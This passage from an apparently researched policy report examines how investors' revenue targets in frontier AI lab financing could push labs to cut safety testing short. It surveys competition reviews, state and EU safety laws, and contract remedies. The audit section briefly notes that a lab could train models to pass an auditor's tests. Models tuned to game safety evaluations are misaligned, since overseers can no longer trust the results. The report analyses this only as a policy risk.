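Microsoft passed that level at OpenAI in 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*. The CMA began looking into the partnership after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, because Microsoft's part in his return suggested that it might have gained actual control. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had a high level of influence but not control, partly because OpenAI had come to rely on it less for computing. Without a change of control, the CMA had no power to investigate further. It added that its decision did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

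The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* found that Google, which has a stake in Anthropic, did not have material influence over it. Officials had considered Google's consultation rights, computing, distribution and funding. Some of Google's rights were in a side letter from October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70m and the two companies together supplied less than 25% of any relevant market. Amazon could advise Anthropic on significant business issues and had a right to hear about any takeover in time to make a counteroffer. Competition Intelligence (2024), a competition law blog, quotes the full decision as accepting that such rights,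 or dependence on a partner, could in principle contribute to material influence.

Anthropic has almost certainly outgrown that exemption. If only 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from the UK, its UK revenue would be about £250m, well above the current £100m threshold. The CMA would still need a new event to investigate, normally within four months. The shares that Amazon received at the November listing might qualify, though they carry no general voting rights.

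A competition inquiry is also poorly suited to this problem. It examines whether a deal leads to higher prices, fewer choices or weaker rivals, whereas a revenue target could make a lab compete harder. A regulator could therefore find nothing wrong with a contract that rewards a lab for releasing models too early.

### What authorities have done since

The US Justice Department came closest to restricting these investments. In its case against Google's search monopoly, it asked a court in November 2024 to ban Google from investing in "query-based AI" products, according to Reason's *Trump and Biden Tried To Break Up Google. Now They've Both Failed* (2025). It dropped the request the following March. According to VideoWeek (2025), the government was still worried about Google's ability to use its capital "to exercise influence in AI companies", and asked for advance notice of new deals instead.

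A month later, two senators wrote to Google and Microsoft that the companies' partnerships might violate antitrust law (Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). Officials have since given more public attention to deals in which a large company takes over a smaller one or its staff. In January the FTC chairman announced that the agency would investigate cases where large technology companies hire a start-up's key people instead of buying it (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). In October the Justice Department was examining Nvidia's $12.9bn purchase of Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026).

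Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its minority investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its customers, distributors and competitors, and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its study, said in November that the stakes create the deep conflicts regulators had worried about.

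The FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over harm to consumers. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency asked both companies for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. In late October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The documents could show whether a lab cut its testing short, but the agency has not said it is looking at investors' terms.

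Competition law may even make restraint harder. An agreement between rivals to hold back products can be illegal, so labs that agree to slow down risk prosecution. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration treated the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Another US official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

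### Why the revenue targets are still secret

Anthropic had to publish its main financing contracts because US rules require a company listing its shares to file material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. OpenAI is still private, and its agreement with Amazon became partly public only because Amazon is a listed company.

Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K lets a company redact a contract term only if the term is both confidential and immaterial. Rijo found this rule cited beside every redaction in Anthropic's contracts. US courts call information material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Since 2019, companies have applied these tests without asking permission first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, can ask for the full text and make a company refile if it disagrees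 with the redactions.

Under this standard, Anthropic has a reasonable case for hiding Google's targets. The $20bn that Google had yet to provide in October was about 15% of Anthropic's cash, and the $10bn left after the listing is about 4%. The case would have been much weaker in April, when the conditional money was larger than any round Anthropic had raised, but Anthropic was private then and didn't have to file anything.

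Whether a term is material also depends on which company is filing. When Amazon blacked out the milestone in its OpenAI deal, it had to consider what mattered to Amazon's shareholders. A term could change OpenAI's research plans but have little effect on Amazon's value. Because the rule is meant to protect investors, a term that matters only to public safety may not count as material for either company.

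Some relationships are hard to trace even without redactions. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships, but both sides named only four of them. The prospectus also defines principal holders and related parties by voting shares. Google and Amazon hold nonvoting stock, so the largest relationships are outside the sections where a reader would expect them.

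The FTC could learn the targets without any change in the law. For its 2025 report, the agency used its power to order companies to answer questions even when it isn't investigating a suspected offence, and it could use that power again. The public might not learn much, since the agency had to black out confidential details last time, but officials could at least check whether release dates cluster just before revenue tests.

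### Laws that hold a lab to its safety framework

Three sets of rules and one voluntary agreement now cover labs' safety frameworks or the controls behind them.

| | Main duty | Power to stop a release | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | None | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | None | $1m, or $3m for a repeat violation |
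| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Keep severe risks within limits set in the framework | Yes, within the EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15m if higher |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | None | None, since it is voluntary |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500m. A lab trying to reach a revenue target would break the law if it secretly skipped a test that its safety framework requires. The act also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, so an employee who reported the skipped test would have some protection.

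But a lab can change the framework first. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could drop a test, release the model and collect a payment before the public knew. Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the act did not require it to keep that promise.

Vague frameworks are also hard to enforce. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The fines are small relative to revenue, since Anthropic takes in $1m about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

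The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a lab from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the lab had written in its framework or promised its investors. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the act close to California's, though New York will require labs to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

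The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have done so. Signatories must decide in advance what level of severe risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if it stays within that level. They must also give the people responsible for managing these risks enough staff, money and computing power, and set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. A bonus for reaching a revenue target could plausibly conflict with that last duty, though the code doesn't mention investors' contracts.

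Labs still set their own risk levels under the code, but they must justify them to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies and to restrict or recall a model in the EU. A fine based on Anthropic's 2026 revenue could exceed $1bn, which is comparable to the value of a tranche. Meta declined to sign the code but is still subject to the AI Act.

*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the White House accord self-regulatory. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it's too early to know what the auditors will check. Companies might find the accord harder to ignore if the FTC treated a broken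 safety promise as deceptive marketing.

### More time after a safety hold

A contract could postpone a revenue test when a lab holds back a model for safety reasons. If the lab held back a finished model for two months, the test would move from the end of December to the end of February. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for such a term in AI investments. The closest known contract term is Google's right to defer part of its funding, but safety concerns do not trigger it.

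A drug company takeover shows how much a fixed date can cost. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $9 a share if the US drug regulator approved three medicines by set dates. The regulator approved one of them 36 days late, after the pandemic had delayed factory inspections, and the shareholders lost the payment, worth about $6.4bn. They sued, alleging that Bristol had deliberately slowed the process, which Bristol denied. Bristol saved money by being late, whereas a lab would lose money, but in both cases the problem is a deadline that makes no exception for careful checking.

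The obvious way to game an extension is to call every model delay a safety hold. A fast-growing lab could gain a lot from this. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $15.6bn higher than a year earlier, so at that pace each extra month would add about $5bn to its trailing revenue. A lab that expected to miss a target by $5bn could announce a hold it didn't need and pass the test a month later. This would cost the investor money but do little harm to safety. Requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the reason for a hold and limiting the total extension to, say, six months would make the rule harder to game.

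An investor that competes with the lab creates a more awkward problem. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the customers Anthropic wants. If Google's contract made it cheaper for Anthropic to keep a model off the market, regulators might suspect Google of paying a competitor to delay. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2013, US courts have treated some payments for delay between drug companies as possible antitrust violations. Basing the extension on an independent finding of danger would help the companies defend it.

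### Paying for an audit

An investor could also pay a tranche only after outsiders had examined the lab's safety work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute to promote independent audits of AI labs, has made the broader suggestion that investors and insurers could create demand for such audits. A few of the venture capital contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg collected took a similar approach, releasing money after clinical tests, but no known investment in a frontier lab depends on a safety audit.

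The lab could choose a lenient auditor, or train its models to do well on the auditor's tests. The auditor would also be under great pressure if $10bn depended on its answer, especially if the lab paid its fee and might hire it again.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules can reduce this problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state regulator and covered 473 plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

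An AI audit could copy the payment rules, but rechecking its results would be harder than having a second inspector measure the same chimney, because experts may disagree about whether a test for deception in a model measures anything useful. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that most of its automated autonomy tests no longer gave useful evidence, so an auditor could learn little from such tests.

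Making payment depend on completing and publishing the audit, whatever the result, would put much less pressure on the auditor, but a lab with terrible results would still get the money. Even so, this is probably the better choice for a first attempt, because if billions of dollars depended on a pass mark, everyone involved would have a reason to make it meaningless.

### Relief from computing bills during a pause

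Purchase commitments put longer-lasting pressure on labs than funding conditions do, so a clause that reduced those commitments during a safety pause could matter more than the other terms. No one is known to have proposed such a clause in AI. The published summaries of Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic mention no exception for a safety pause.

Gas contracts offer a partial precedent. If a buyer has promised to pay for a minimum amount of gas but uses less, it can often take the rest of what it paid for in a later year. A lab with a similar right would still pay its bills on time, but it could use the capacity after the pause instead of losing it.

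A supplier might agree to go further, because it can rent the chips to someone else. One cloud company noted in an internal document, obtained by FTC staff, that it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its AI partner ran out of money. Suppose a lab doesn't need a third of its Amazon capacity during a six-month hold. At the average rate of $11bn a year, that third costs about $1.8bn. If Amazon could rent it to others at a 20% discount, it would lose only about $370m. The lab could compensate Amazon for that loss and still save more than $1.4bn.

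This would work much less well if several labs paused together, because few customers would want the spare chips. Banks that lend against the rent a lab pays would also object and would probably charge more to finance a lease with an escape clause.

The main way to game this term would be to call a commercial setback a safety pause. A lab whose sales were falling could announce a pause, cut its computing bills and continue selling its existing models. To prevent this, a contract could require the lab to stop training or selling a model it would otherwise have profited from, and to let outsiders check that it has done so. Even then, it would be hard to prove that a weak model would have made money.

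### Publishing the milestones

If labs published their revenue targets and the dates when those targets are assessed, outsiders could check whether labs release models earlier or spend less time testing them as an assessment approaches. No published contract from these deals requires the companies to disclose this information. There is also no clear public campaign for such disclosure, although the senators' 2025 letters asked for more openness about the partnerships generally.

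But publishing a revenue target could increase the pressure to meet it. Companies that only just met analysts' forecasts had higher injury rates, and a published target would work like another forecast. Missing it would embarrass the lab and might lower its share price, even if the lab didn't need the investor's money.

Delayed publication would avoid much of this. A lab could give its targets to its directors, safety auditors and regulators when it signs the contract, and publish each target after its test date. Researchers could still compare past targets with past releases.

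A publication rule would need to cover side letters as well as the main contract, because the companies could otherwise put a modest target in the published contract and agree on a tougher one in private. The CMA did not notice Google's side letter with Anthropic for about eighteen months.

### Evidence from loans with environmental targets

Since 2017, banks and bond investors have lent companies money at interest rates that depend on whether the companies meet environmental or social targets. A company might pay slightly less if it cuts its emissions and slightly more if it doesn't. These loans are the closest large-scale test of whether a financing contract can make a company pursue a goal that doesn't directly earn money.

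Kim, Kumar, Lee and Oh (2022), in *ESG Lending*, found that many borrowers disclosed little about their targets, and that these borrowers' environmental and social ratings tended to get worse after they took out the loans. Lenders said they wanted the opposite, though this doesn't prove that the loans caused the decline.

Bonds are easier to study because their terms are public. Kölbel and Lambillon found in *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022) that issuers often saved more in interest by promising to meet a target than they would have to pay for missing it, so those issuers would profit even if they did nothing. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) describes how companies can shrink the penalty further by setting the target date close to the bond's maturity or keeping a right to repay the bond early.

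The Italian energy company Enel promised to cut its emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour by 2023 but reached only 160, so it had to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on several of its bonds. Enel blamed government orders to burn more coal during the energy crisis. The case shows that investors can enforce a clear, measurable target, but also that a company may accept the penalty when something more urgent comes up, as a lab might if a rival were about to release a better model.

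On a $10bn loan, Enel's penalty would cost a lab $25m a year. The two-month delay in the earlier example cost the lab $500m in profit, as much as twenty years of penalties. To deter an early release, a safety term would need a far larger penalty than most environmental terms carry, which would give the lab a much stronger reason to dispute whether it had broken the term.
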